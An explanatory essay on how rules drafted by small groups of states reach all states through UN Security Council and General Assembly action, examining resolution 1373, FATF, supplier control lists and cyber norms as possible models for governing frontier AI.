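# Making small-group rules universal through the United Nations, and whether it could work for frontier AI

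## Clubs, universal bodies and the legal force of UN texts

Small groups of states often write international rules that the United Nations (UN) later imposes on every state or urges every state to adopt. Governments have used this route against terrorist financing, money laundering, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the trade in diamonds that fund wars. Some people want to use it for the most capable AI systems too.

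Resolution 1373 is a rule of this kind. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the 11 September attacks, the fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted unanimously that every state, including those without a seat on the Council, must make it a crime to fund terrorism, freeze the assets of people who commit or attempt terrorist acts, and deny them safe haven. The meeting lasted three minutes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). The Council also called on all states to report within 90 days on what they had done.

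### Who writes a rule, whom it binds and who can change it

A club is a group of states that chooses its own members and writes rules without other states taking part. One example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes the standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7, a group of large, rich democracies, founded it in 1989.

A universal body is an organization open to every state, or an organ of such an organization that can address all its members. Article 4 of the United Nations Charter, the UN's founding treaty, opens membership to all "peace-loving states" that accept the Charter's obligations and are able and willing to carry them out. The Security Council has only fifteen seats but counts as a universal body because its decisions apply to every UN member. Universalization means extending a small group's rule to all states, whether by binding decision,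 endorsement or pressure.

The states that draft a rule, the states it binds and the states that may change it can be different groups. In an ordinary treaty they are the same. These states negotiate the text, each decides whether to join, and the parties amend it among themselves. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, describes two principles behind this arrangement. States are free to refuse a rule, by not signing a treaty or by objecting persistently while a custom forms, and the states that make a rule do so as legal equals. In his account, the Security Council overrode both principles when it created general duties for all states in resolution 1373.

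The group that drafts a resolution can be even smaller than the group that votes on it. In 2004 the Council adopted resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and smugglers. According to the Acronym Institute, the early drafts formally circulated only among the five permanent members, although other governments, journalists and campaigners managed to follow the talks and comment on them. All fifteen Council members then voted on the resolution, which bound every state.

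FATF's members write and revise its standards, and non-member states that adopt them have no vote on changes. Depending on its wording, a state's promise to follow a club's standard can therefore commit it to any later revisions as well.

### What the General Assembly can do

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost any international question and make recommendations on it. A recommendation on peace and security needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and most other questions need a simple majority. Members have no legal duty to follow a recommendation, however large the majority behind it. The main exception is for the UN's internal affairs, where the Assembly approves the budget and members must pay the shares it sets.

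The Assembly also may not make recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks for them. The Assembly must refer to the Council any question of peace and security that calls for action.

Namibia's history shows the limits of the Assembly's powers. South Africa governed the territory under a mandate, an international grant of authority dating from the League of Nations, and the Assembly voted to end it. The International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* upheld that vote. The Court reasoned that although the Assembly can in principle only make recommendations, it can make determinations with legal effect in specific cases within its competence. But the Assembly had no power to make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council.

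### What the Security Council can do

In Article 24, UN members give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25 they agree to "accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A state thus consents once, when it joins the UN, and must then comply even with decisions it dislikes. The International Court of Justice said in the Namibia case that a decision binds Council members that voted against it and UN members that have no seat on the Council.

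Article 103 provides that a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement if the two conflict. A government therefore cannot use a conflicting trade or extradition treaty to justify disobeying a Council decision.

Chapter VII of the UN Charter covers threats to the peace, breaches of the peace and acts of aggression. Under Article 39, the Security Council first determines that one of these exists, then recommends or decides what to do. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force and gives as examples interrupting trade, transport and communications, and breaking diplomatic relations. Article 42 covers military action.

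Article 2 keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but it exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. This exemption removes one obstacle to the Council ordering changes in national criminal or banking law.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, which leaves the Council wide discretion. In resolution 1373 the Council reaffirmed that any act of international terrorism is such a threat. In resolution 1540 it found the same of the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as it had declared in 1992. According to a Chatham House briefing, this finding gave the Council the power to make binding rules on proliferation. Neither resolution is limited to one country or one war, and lawyers disagree about whether the Charter allows such general legislation. A binding Council decision on AI would very probably have to begin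 with a finding that some use or property of AI threatens international peace.

The votes are a harder obstacle than the definitions. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit on the Council permanently, and the General Assembly elects ten other members for two-year terms. Under Article 27, a decision on anything except procedure needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any permanent member can therefore veto a text by voting no. In practice, an abstention does not count as a veto.

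A text needs nine of the fifteen members' votes, so it can also fail without a veto if seven members withhold theirs. Both rules came into play on 25 March 2024, when the Council was debating a ceasefire in Gaza. A Russian amendment failed for lack of support, with three votes in favour, the United States against and eleven members abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Immediate Ceasefire in Gaza for Month of Ramadan* (2024). The Council then adopted the resolution by fourteen votes to none, with the United States abstaining.

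The veto also protects existing decisions. Resolution 1373 has no expiry date, and only a new Council decision could repeal or soften it, so a single permanent member could keep it in force against the wishes of the other fourteen members. States that accept a rule through the Council should expect it to be hard to amend, and most of them will have no vote on any amendment.

Anyone seeking a universal rule through these two organs has to choose between wide participation and binding force. All members can vote on a General Assembly text, but it does not bind them. A Security Council decision binds all members, but only fifteen of them vote on it, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

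### Which paragraphs bind

A Council resolution has a preamble, which gives reasons, and numbered operative paragraphs, most of which open with a verb. A single resolution usually mixes paragraphs that create duties with paragraphs that do not, so calling the whole resolution "binding" is often imprecise. Drafters usually don't mark the difference by citing Article 25. The United Nations *Repertory of Practice*, a record of how UN organs apply the Charter, counts only four resolutions between 1985 and 1999 that did so expressly. Readers have to go by the wording, and the verb usually shows whether a paragraph creates a duty.

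When the Security Council "decides that all States shall" do something, it creates a legal duty. It used this wording in the first two paragraphs of resolution 1373, which require states to freeze assets, criminalize terrorist financing and deny safe haven. The third paragraph only "calls upon all States" to take steps such as exchanging information and joining the 1999 treaty against terrorist financing, so a state that stayed out of the treaty broke no legal duty under the resolution. The Acronym Institute reads resolution 1540 the same way. In its view, the first three operative paragraphs, which say "all States shall", are legally binding, and the rest carry only political weight.

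"Urges" is weaker still. In March 2019 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2462 on terrorist financing. The United Nations' *Security Council adopts landmark resolution on countering terrorism financing* (2019) describes it as the Council's first resolution devoted wholly to that subject. The resolution urges all countries to implement the FATF Recommendations, which FATF (2019) welcomed the same day. This is an endorsement, meaning a UN text that welcomes or urges the use of an outside standard without making it legally binding.

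The verb in a resolution is strong evidence of what the Security Council meant, but it is not conclusive. In the Namibia case, some argued that the Council's resolutions only urged states to act, because the key paragraphs began with "calls upon". The International Court of Justice answered that whether a resolution binds depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and all other relevant circumstances. Applying that test, it held that the paragraphs were binding, including one that called upon all states to avoid certain dealings with South Africa. It also rejected the view that only decisions under Chapter VII are binding, since Article 25 covers "the decisions of the Security Council" without that limit. The judges adopted the conclusion about UN members' duties by eleven votes to four.

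Governments disagreed publicly over the same issue after the Gaza vote of March 2024. In *Resolution 2728 (2024)*, the UN Security Council "demands" an immediate ceasefire for the month of Ramadan and the release of all hostages. Chapter VII does not appear in the text, and "decides" appears only in the closing formula that keeps the subject on the Council's agenda. The American ambassador called the resolution "non-binding". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the elected members, who had drafted the resolution, said at a press conference that all Council resolutions are binding, but that the South Korean representative wavered, noting that this one lacked the word "decide". In a report carried by China Daily (2024), a UN spokesman said that Council resolutions are "as binding as international law is".

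Even the number of states that considered the resolution binding is uncertain. *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) lists China, Slovenia, Sierra Leone and Yemen as states that confirmed it was binding. But in the United Nations summary of the meeting, Yemen's representative, speaking for the Arab Group, called it a first step "leading to a binding resolution", which suggests that he did not think this one was binding.

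On the day of the vote, Hannah Birkenkötter argued in Verfassungsblog's *Why Today's UN Security Council Resolution Demanding an Immediate Ceasefire* (2024) that the resolution creates a legal duty. She argued that the Namibia opinion answers the objection about Chapter VII. In her view, the absence of the word "decides" proves little, because the Council cannot create a ceasefire by deciding that there is one and can only require the parties to stop. She also argued that "demands" should be enough to bind states, since the weaker "calls upon" was enough over Namibia. *Gaza war*, from the University of Liverpool, also treats "demands" as mandatory language.

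Her point about Chapter VII is hard to fault. The comparison of verbs is a little weaker than it looks, because the Court had relied on a preamble in which the Council reminded members of their obligations under Article 25, and resolution 2728 has no such reminder. If all the circumstances count, some weight must also go to the fact that a permanent member able to block the text let it through and called it non-binding. The argument that the resolution creates a duty still seems stronger. But drafters who want to avoid this dispute write "Acting under Chapter VII" and "Decides that all States shall", as they did in resolutions 1373 and 1540.

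### The four main cases, and frontier AI

Resolution 1373 (2001) obliges every state to suppress the financing of terrorism. According to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Resolution 1540 (2004) obliges every state to refrain from supporting non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to adopt and enforce laws against them. Non-state actors are people or groups not acting under a state's lawful authority, such as terrorist groups or smuggling networks. The Security Council has urged all states to implement the FATF Recommendations, a club's standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Under the Kimberley Process, in operation since 2003, participating governments certify that the rough diamonds they export have not financed rebel wars.

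Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be well behind it the next.

Rules for frontier AI have so far come from AI companies, individual governments and small groups such as the G7. This is mainly because only a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the leading models. Those companies and their home governments hold most of the technical knowledge and most of the power to enforce a rule. A few parties can also agree faster than 193 UN members. Most states have had little say in the rules, though people everywhere may use the models or be harmed by them.

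## How a universal body takes over a small group's standard

A small group's rule can reach every state through the UN in five ways. They differ in who controls the text afterwards, which determines what happens when the small group changes its rule.

### The five routes

The Security Council can write general duties itself. Lawyers often call this Security Council legislation, meaning a binding decision that sets duties for all states, has no time limit and is not tied to a single conflict. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are the usual examples. The small group here is the Council, which can revise the rule only by a new decision. *The Security Council as Global Legislator*, by Popovski, Lang and colleagues, also covers resolutions on piracy, child soldiers and the protection of civilians, but a resolution on a broad theme does not always make law. Noëlle Quénivet calls the Council a "global executive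 but not global legislator" in the title of her chapter on child soldiers.

When the Security Council endorses a standard, as it did with the FATF Recommendations in 2019, the group that wrote the standard keeps control of it, and each state remains free to decline it.

Under incorporation by reference, a UN decision or treaty creates a legal duty, and a list or standard written by others determines what the duty covers. A government that ignores the incorporated standard therefore breaches that duty.

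In expert drafting, the universal body appoints the small group. The Assembly sets the subject, the Secretary-General picks the states that will send experts, and the Assembly recommends the result to all members. The group differs from a club because its members do not choose one another and its work ends when it reports.

Lenders and markets can also spread a standard before the UN takes it up. Governments adopt it to keep their access to credit, banking or trade, and a UN text follows.

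### Control lists in the North Korea sanctions

The governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on conditions for exporting nuclear equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, publishes the group's documents. According to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), seven states began the group's talks in London in 1975, after a nuclear explosion the year before had shown that countries could misuse civilian technology. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export licences. The group keeps two lists, one of items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment equipment, and one of "dual-use" goods that ordinary industry also needs.

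On 13 October 2006, four days after North Korea's first nuclear test, France sent the President of the Security Council a list of nuclear items. The UN issued it as *Letter dated 13 October 2006 from the Permanent Representative of France* (2006). The annexed pages in the UN's Spanish edition (2006) still carry the suppliers' own document number, INFCIRC/254/Rev.8/Part 1. A companion document, the UN's *2006 List of items, materials, equipment, goods and technology* (2006), reproduced the annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missile technology. Another document listed chemical and biological items.

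The next day the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718. The resolution cited the documents by number instead of describing the forbidden nuclear and missile goods, and it prohibited every state from supplying the listed items to North Korea. States also had to stop buying such items from North Korea and prevent related technical training and advice. Lists that suppliers had followed voluntarily thus became binding on every UN member, though only for dealings with North Korea. China voted in favour, although it is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime and had no vote on the regime's list.

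Resolution 1718 also created a committee of all the Council's members that can amend the lists. The committee soon replaced the chemical and biological list mentioned in the resolution with one dated 1 November 2006, according to *S/2006/853* (2006) from Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council's work.

The UN sanctions rules name a particular edition of a club's list, and that edition binds until the Committee or the Council names another, even if the club has since issued a new one. Lawyers call this a static reference. In 2013 the Nuclear Suppliers Group finished a three-year review of its lists and agreed on 54 amendments. On 2 April 2014 the Committee replaced its editions of the two nuclear lists with newer ones and updated the missile list (UN, 2014). The Council had requested the updates in resolution 2094, according to Security Council Report's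 *S/2014/253*.

The UN's lists have since fallen behind the group's. As of November 2025, the newest nuclear editions in the UN's *Lists of Items Prohibited for Export* dated from 8 November 2016. The IAEA has published a later amendment to the edition of the dual-use list that the UN cites, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group announced another update in July 2025. The group's own procedure adds to the delay. According to its *Guidelines*, the group posts changes on its website every year but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years. Member governments may wait for the official version before they apply a change.

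The gap probably matters little for North Korea, because the Council later banned whole classes of goods, including all industrial machinery in resolution 2397 of 2017. According to the IAEA document, the suppliers took the view in 2019 that UN resolutions already prohibited supplying North Korea with anything on their lists. Under narrower sanctions, an item the suppliers added after the UN's last update could escape the ban.

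The delay also protects states outside the group. If the UN rule followed the suppliers' lists automatically, 48 governments could change the legal duties of 145 others without giving them a vote. The suppliers acknowledge that outsiders already object to requirements "made without their participation". A state outside the group can formally declare that it follows the guidelines, but this gives it no rights within the group.

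The duties in resolution 1718 remained in force after the UN lost the panel of experts that investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024. Later that year eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

### "Generally accepted" standards at sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea handles revisions differently, by not naming a particular edition of the rules it refers to. Article 211 requires each party to have pollution laws for ships flying its flag that are at least as effective as "generally accepted international rules and standards". The convention's negotiators expected governments to write the technical rules elsewhere, mainly at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping.

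Lawyers call this a dynamic reference, because the duty changes when the outside standard changes. In January 2020, for example, the IMO's general limit on sulphur in ships' fuel fell from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent. Once such a limit is generally accepted, parties to the convention must match it, even though the convention itself has not been amended.

No organization certifies which standards are "generally accepted", and lawyers disagree about how much acceptance is enough. The question matters most to a state that joined the law of the sea convention but not the treaty containing a standard, because the convention may oblige it to meet that standard anyway.

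The IMO is open to every UN member, so a government that must follow a revised shipping rule could have taken part in the revision. A similar clause pointing to the Nuclear Suppliers Group would be much harder to defend. The sea clauses therefore offer only weak support for a dynamic reference to a closed group.

### Endorsing the Hague Code

The Hague Code of Conduct is a political commitment on ballistic missiles. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime wrote the first draft, then opened the negotiations to other states. Ninety-three states subscribed at its launch in The Hague in November 2002. Subscribers promise to show restraint in developing and testing missiles, make yearly declarations about their missile and space-rocket programmes, and give advance notice of launches. The Code has no inspectors or penalties.

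The club kept its control list and closed membership, and offered other states a separate, looser text. Any state can subscribe to that text, including one the club would not admit. This did not make the club's export controls universal.

The General Assembly has supported the Code in a series of resolutions. In December 2022 it adopted one by 167 votes to 2, with 9 abstentions, according to nonproliferation.eu's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution A/RES/77/58 in support of the HCoC* (2022). The Assembly welcomed that 143 states had subscribed and invited the others to join. Thirty governments, most of them members of the missile club, sponsored the next draft in October 2024. The Assembly adopted it that December by 172 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2024).

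These majorities make commitment to the Code look stronger than it is. At least 24 of the states that voted yes in 2022 had not subscribed to the Code, since only 143 states had done so. Subscribing commits a government to report on its missiles, which a yes vote does not. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, which all have substantial missile programmes, have not subscribed.

The subscribers can revise the Code without the Assembly's permission, and a revision creates no duty for anyone else. The Assembly returns to the subject regularly and can welcome a new version in its next resolution or withhold its support, but it cannot change the text.

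### Cyber norms from appointed experts

The Assembly had more control over the 2015 cyber norms because it created the group that wrote them. In resolution 68/243, it asked the Secretary-General to set up a group of experts on information technology security, drawn fairly from the world's regions. The group's report, *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (UN, 2015), lists 20 participating states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council and countries such as Brazil, Kenya, Malaysia and Pakistan. The experts met four times between July 2014 and June 2015 and agreed on the report by consensus.

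The experts recommended eleven norms. Among other things, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, and it should not attack another country's computer emergency teams. It should also respond to requests for help when a country's critical infrastructure is under attack, and encourage people to report software vulnerabilities. The experts noted that developing countries might not be able to apply all of the norms until they had more technical capacity.

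The experts described the norms as voluntary and non-binding, and wrote that they do not prohibit anything international law otherwise allows. But some of the content overlaps with existing law. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure covers a state's activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a state that breaks the norm also breaks a legal duty that existed before the report.

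The Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 on 23 December 2015, according to the UN. It adopted the resolution unanimously and welcomed the experts' report, according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national and international cyber policies. The text in Digital Watch's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015) calls upon member states "to be guided" by the report. "Calls upon" is only a recommendation when the Assembly uses it, unlike when the Security Council used it over Namibia.

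A powerful government can still get much of what it wants through such a group. Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* (2015) says Politico called the report a "breakthrough" because it contained norms that the United States had been promoting. China, Russia and four Central Asian states had proposed a rival code of conduct, which the experts only noted. But American influence over the norms had limits, because Chinese and Russian experts also had to agree to the final text, and any expert could have blocked it.

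The group's agreement was also hard to repeat. The 2015 experts could not revise their norms because their mandate had ended. The Assembly asked for a new group in 2016, but that group finished in June 2017 without an agreed report, so the 2015 norms stayed as they were.

The Assembly later opened the discussion to all members through a working group. In a later UN text, reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, states reaffirmed the eleven norms but again called them voluntary, so the norms remained nonbinding even with broader participation. In 2024 the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a text on the 2021–2025 working group without a vote, according to the disarmament organization Reaching Critical Will.

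### When lenders and markets act first

Banks and lenders can make it expensive for a government to ignore a standard that no treaty requires it to follow. The FATF Recommendations spread largely in this way, and UN support came later. In 2012 FATF issued a new Recommendation 7, on freezing the assets of people involved in weapons proliferation. In March 2013 the UN Security Council (2013) welcomed it in the preamble of resolution 2094 on North Korea and urged states to use FATF's guidance. In that resolution the Council also requested new control lists, and it had its committee incorporate other clubs' lists into the same set of sanctions as binding rules.

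When a club revises such a standard, the new version takes effect in practice once reviewers and banks start using it, whether or not the UN ever adopts it. Central bankers and supervisors from a small group of rich countries wrote the 1988 Basel accord on bank capital, which spread to more than a hundred countries without the Security Council requiring it.

This makes the UN's contribution hard to measure. If many states adopt a standard after the Council endorses it, the endorsement may have persuaded them, or they may have been responding to lenders all along. The order of events and evidence of what governments feared would happen if they refused help distinguish these explanations.

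### The routes compared

The table covers the main cases and the examples above. For resolutions 1373 and 1540, "no automatic penalty" means the Council would have to make a further decision to punish a state.

| Case and route | Drafter | Legal force | Who can update the text | Monitoring | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1373: general duties | Security Council | Binding on all UN members | Security Council, subject to veto | Council committee, state reports and visits | No automatic penalty |
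| Resolution 1540: general duties | Mainly the five permanent members | Binding on all UN members | Security Council, subject to veto | Council committee and state reports | No automatic penalty |
| Resolution 1718 lists: incorporation, static | Supplier groups; later also the Council and its committee | Binding on all UN members, for North Korea only | Clubs revise their own lists; the Council or its committee decides which edition binds | Council committee; expert panel until 2024 | Asset freezes on people and firms that the Council or committee names |
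| Law of the sea standards: incorporation, dynamic | Mainly the IMO | Binding on parties once "generally accepted" | Mainly the IMO | Flag states and port inspections | Fines or detention of ships |
| FATF Recommendations: markets, then endorsement | FATF | UN urges their use; national laws bind | FATF | Mutual evaluation by other states' experts | Public listing; costlier or lost banking |
| Kimberley Process: endorsement, backed by trade limits | Governments, with industry and campaign groups | UN support is not binding; national laws bind | Participants, by consensus | Reports and review visits | Suspension and loss of trade with participants |
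| Hague Code: endorsement | Missile club at first, then a wider group | Political commitment by subscribers | Subscribing states | Declarations and launch notices, without inspection | None |
| 2015 cyber norms: expert drafting | Experts from 20 states | Voluntary | New UN group or all-member working group | No formal review | None |

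## Resolution 1373 and the duty to suppress terrorist financing

The day after the 11 September attacks, the Security Council's resolution 1368 declared any act of international terrorism a threat to international peace. The United States then drafted a much broader text. As Ahrnens recounts in *A Quest for Legitimacy* (2007), American diplomats showed it to the other four permanent members on 26 September and discussed it informally with the whole Council on 27 September. The Council adopted it as resolution 1373 the next evening, reportedly without changing the American wording.

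According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *4385th meeting* (2001), the session opened at 9.55 p.m. and closed at 10 p.m. It lasted five minutes, not the three stated in the United Nations press release. The French president of the Council introduced the draft, the members voted by show of hands, and nobody explained their vote. States outside the Council had no part in the talks. Even the Council members' diplomats had little time to consult their governments, according to Mirzaei Yengejeh (2016), in *Law-Making by the Security Council in Areas of Counter-Terrorism And Non-Proliferation*. The Financial Times later reported that diplomats who drafted the text admitted they had not considered all its possible consequences.

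Few governments complained at first. At an open meeting on 18 January 2002, 23 states from outside the Council asked to speak, and Ahrnens found that none of them expressed regret about what the Council had done. Sympathy with the United States partly explained this, but it faded within a few years.

### What paragraphs 1 to 3 require

The first paragraph of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* deals with money and sets four binding duties:

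- prevent and suppress the financing of terrorist acts;
- make it a crime to provide or collect funds for such acts, whether the person intends that use or only knows of it;
- freeze without delay the assets of people who commit, attempt or help with terrorist acts, and of companies they control;
- prohibit everyone in the country from giving such people money or financial services.

The resolution's second paragraph adds seven binding duties that go well beyond finance. States must give terrorists no support, "active or passive", and deny them safe haven. They must stop people from using their territory to attack other countries, bring offenders to justice, and punish terrorist acts as serious crimes. They must also control their borders and guard against forged travel documents.

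These duties cover some cooperation between states, and the third paragraph, whose seven items are only requests, covers the rest. Governments must help each other obtain evidence for criminal cases and warn each other of planned attacks. The Council only asked them to speed up the exchange of operational information and to make cooperation agreements with other states. The third paragraph also contains the resolution's only mention of human rights, in an item about checking asylum seekers.

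Before Resolution 1373, whenever the Security Council imposed duties on all states over terrorism, it did so against a named target. In 1999, for example, it ordered states to freeze the Taliban's assets, and a UN committee drew up the list of names. Resolution 1373 has no list, so each government decides for itself who is a terrorist and whose bank account to freeze.

### The treaty behind the resolution

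Much of the resolution's wording on financing came from the UN General Assembly's *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* (1999). According to a treaty document of the US Congress, the treaty began as a French-led initiative in the G8 (the G7 plus Russia), and a UN committee worked from a draft by France, the United States and other G8 members. But the committee belonged to the General Assembly, so states outside the G8 could argue over the text, and each could then decide whether to join.

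The treaty needed 22 ratifications to take effect. When the Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, only Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism*). Fifty states had signed, but a signature does not bind a state to a treaty that requires ratification. Of the fifteen governments that voted for the resolution, only the British had ratified the treaty. The United States ratified it nine months later.

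On terrorist financing, the Council took the core of a treaty that was already open to every state and made it binding without each state's consent. It did not have to invent a rule or extend one that belonged to a closed group. Whether the Charter allows the Council to bind states in this way is a separate dispute.

The Council also left a good deal of the treaty behind.

| Subject | 1999 Convention | Resolution 1373 |
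|---|---|---|
| What it is a crime to fund | Acts covered by nine listed treaties, and other acts meant to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government | "Terrorist acts", with no definition |
| Treaties a state has not joined | The state may exclude them from the offence | No exclusion |
| Cases inside one country | Mostly exempt | No exemption |
| What to freeze | Money used or set aside for the offence, and its proceeds | All assets of people who commit or help with terrorist acts |
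| Suspects' rights | Fair treatment, human rights law, contact with their own government | None mentioned |
| Extradition | A state may refuse if the request aims to punish someone for race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion | No such exception |
| Companies and banks | Companies liable; banks must identify customers and report suspicious transactions | No specific rules |
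| Leaving | One year's notice | No exit; only the Council can end the duty |

The most important change was to the offence. The drafters copied almost exactly the treaty's wording on funds provided "by any means, directly or indirectly", with intent or knowledge. But they dropped "unlawfully" and replaced the treaty's description of the acts that nobody may fund with "terrorist acts".

Mirzaei Yengejeh rightly argues that this made the resolution's offence broader than the treaty's. But he describes the treaty as covering only the acts in the nine other treaties it lists, such as hijacking and hostage-taking. He leaves out its general clause on violence against civilians, which comes close to a definition of terrorism. The Council mainly removed the treaty's outer limit, under which an act that endangers nobody and falls outside the nine listed treaties is not terrorism.

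The Convention's opt-out, which the resolution does not offer, also had practical value for small states. When the Bahamas ratified the Convention in 2005, it excluded five of the nine listed treaties because it had not joined them. Bahrain had excluded six the year before.

Although the resolution left out the safeguards, governments were still bound by their existing human rights treaties and could carry out every duty in the resolution while respecting them. But a government that drafted its law from the resolution alone would have found the powers without the limits that the terrorist financing treaty set out alongside them.

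Mirzai Yengejeh also asks why the Council urged states to join the Convention if the resolution already bound them. One answer is that the Convention contains useful provisions that the resolution lacks. For example, it settles which courts may try a suspect, and a state that extradites only under a treaty can use it as the legal basis. It is less convincing that the resolution was a stopgap until the Convention took effect, because the resolution stayed in force after that happened in April 2002.

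### Reports, ratifications and other effects

Many states missed the 90-day deadline for reporting to a new committee made up of all the Council's members, and in January 2003 the Council was still pressing those that had not reported. All 191 states then in the UN eventually filed a first report, which is remarkable because the paragraph on reporting only "calls upon" states to do so. But each report was a government's own account of its laws, so filing one did not prove that the laws worked.

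The 1999 Convention gained four parties in its first twenty months. It had 52 a year after the resolution and 107 by the end of 2003. The Nuclear Energy Agency now counts 191. Iran joined only in October 2025.

The resolution probably does not explain the whole rise. Seven states signed the treaty between 11 September and the vote, so the attacks alone had already prompted some governments to act. In October 2001 FATF also told countries to ratify, and it could penalise those that refused. Several governments that had voted for the resolution took years to join the treaty. Ireland, Jamaica and Bangladesh joined in 2005 and China in 2006. Mirzaei Yengejeh concludes that the resolution had a limited effect on ratification of the counter-terrorism treaties as a group. The increase for this treaty was large, but nobody can say how many of those states would have joined anyway.

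The resolution set no penalty for violations, which left powerful states room to propose their own. The European Union wrote a standard clause for its agreements with other countries that requires "full implementation" of the resolution, without defining the term. President Putin wrote to the Security Council that Russia might have to use force in self-defence because Georgia was violating the resolution. China, by contrast, held that only the Council's committee could judge whether a state had complied.

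### Broad offences under an undefined word

Governments had failed to agree on a definition of terrorism since the General Assembly took up the subject in 1972, mainly because some wanted to exempt national liberation movements. Grodin, in *Making the World Safe for Democracy*, cites the American official Eric Rosand, who argues that the resolution's sponsors left out a definition to avoid a long and divisive debate.

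That is a fair defence of the omission, since a dispute over the definition could have delayed the resolution for months or blocked it. The drafters had a definition available in the Convention's clause on violence against civilians, but copying it might well have reopened the argument. When Egypt, Jordan and Syria later joined the Convention, each declared that armed struggle against foreign occupation was not terrorism.

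Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who chaired the new committee, offered a substitute for a definition. If the question arose, the committee would treat an act as terrorism when all fifteen members agreed that it was. This let the committee work, but it did not limit what national parliaments could put in their criminal law.

Saudi Arabia's 2014 law on terrorism and its financing shows how broadly a government could define terrorism. It included acts intended to disturb public order or harm the reputation of the state. Neither would count under the 1999 Convention, because neither requires violence against anyone. Funding a peaceful critic could therefore amount to funding terrorism under the Saudi law.

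Ethiopia's Anti-Terrorism Proclamation of 2009 covered serious damage to property and serious disruption of public services when done to advance a political, religious or ideological cause by coercing the government. A strike or a road blockade could fit that description. The penalties ran from 15 years in prison to death. In 2012 an Ethiopian court used the law to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years. Parliament replaced the law in 2020.

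Both governments had jailed critics before they passed these laws and might have done so without any UN resolution. The Council required every state to have serious terrorism offences but set no limit on what they could cover. It did not ask for offences this broad, but a government could present a repressive law as compliance. The legal scholar Kim Scheppele found that national definitions of terrorism came to "reflect the political programs of the individual states".

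The Council answered this criticism gradually. In January 2003, sixteen months after imposing the duties, it declared in resolution 1456 that states must make sure their counter-terrorism measures comply with international law, including human rights, refugee and humanitarian law. By then many governments had already written their laws.

In October 2004, after the school siege in Beslan, the Council came close to defining terrorism. Resolution 1566 describes acts that are intended to cause death or serious injury or to take hostages, that aim to terrorize people or coerce a government, and that are already offences under the counter-terrorism treaties. But the Council did not call this a definition or order states to use it, so broader national laws stayed in place.

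Resolution 1624 of September 2005 dealt with incitement to terrorism. Mirzaei Yengejeh writes that it obligated states to prohibit incitement by law, but the text only "calls upon" them to do so, and the Council did not invoke Chapter VII. The resolution also repeats that states must respect international law, and its preamble mentions freedom of expression. Even so, it encouraged governments to punish speech connected with terrorism when they had no common definition of terrorism.

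### Foreign fighters and later duties

In September 2014 the Council again imposed binding rules. Thousands of people were travelling to Syria and Iraq to join the Islamic State and similar groups, and many countries had no law against the journey itself. Resolution 2178, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII, required every state to make it a serious crime to travel or try to travel abroad for terrorist acts or training. States also had to criminalize paying for such travel and organizing it.

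The clause in resolution 2178 on paying for travel reuses resolution 1373's wording on providing or collecting funds, which came from the 1999 Convention. More than a hundred states sponsored the text, giving the Council wider open support than in 2001. This time, a binding paragraph also requires states to comply with human rights, refugee and humanitarian law when they suppress recruitment and travel. The resolution again left terrorism undefined, so whether a particular journey is a crime can depend on which country prosecutes the traveller.

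The Council did not always use binding language. Earlier in 2014, in resolution 2133, it called on states to keep terrorists from profiting from ransoms, and Argentina noted that the text created no new obligation.

In his 2016 thesis, Mirzaei Yengejeh considered it "almost inconceivable" that the Council would make law this way again, given the legal challenges to its earlier resolutions and their uneven implementation. Thirteen months after he defended the thesis, the Council adopted resolution 2396, which required member states to develop the capability to use airline passenger records and to collect biometric data to identify terrorists. In 2019 it imposed binding requirements on terrorist financing again, in resolution 2462.

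## Resolution 1540 and the duty to keep weapons from non-state actors

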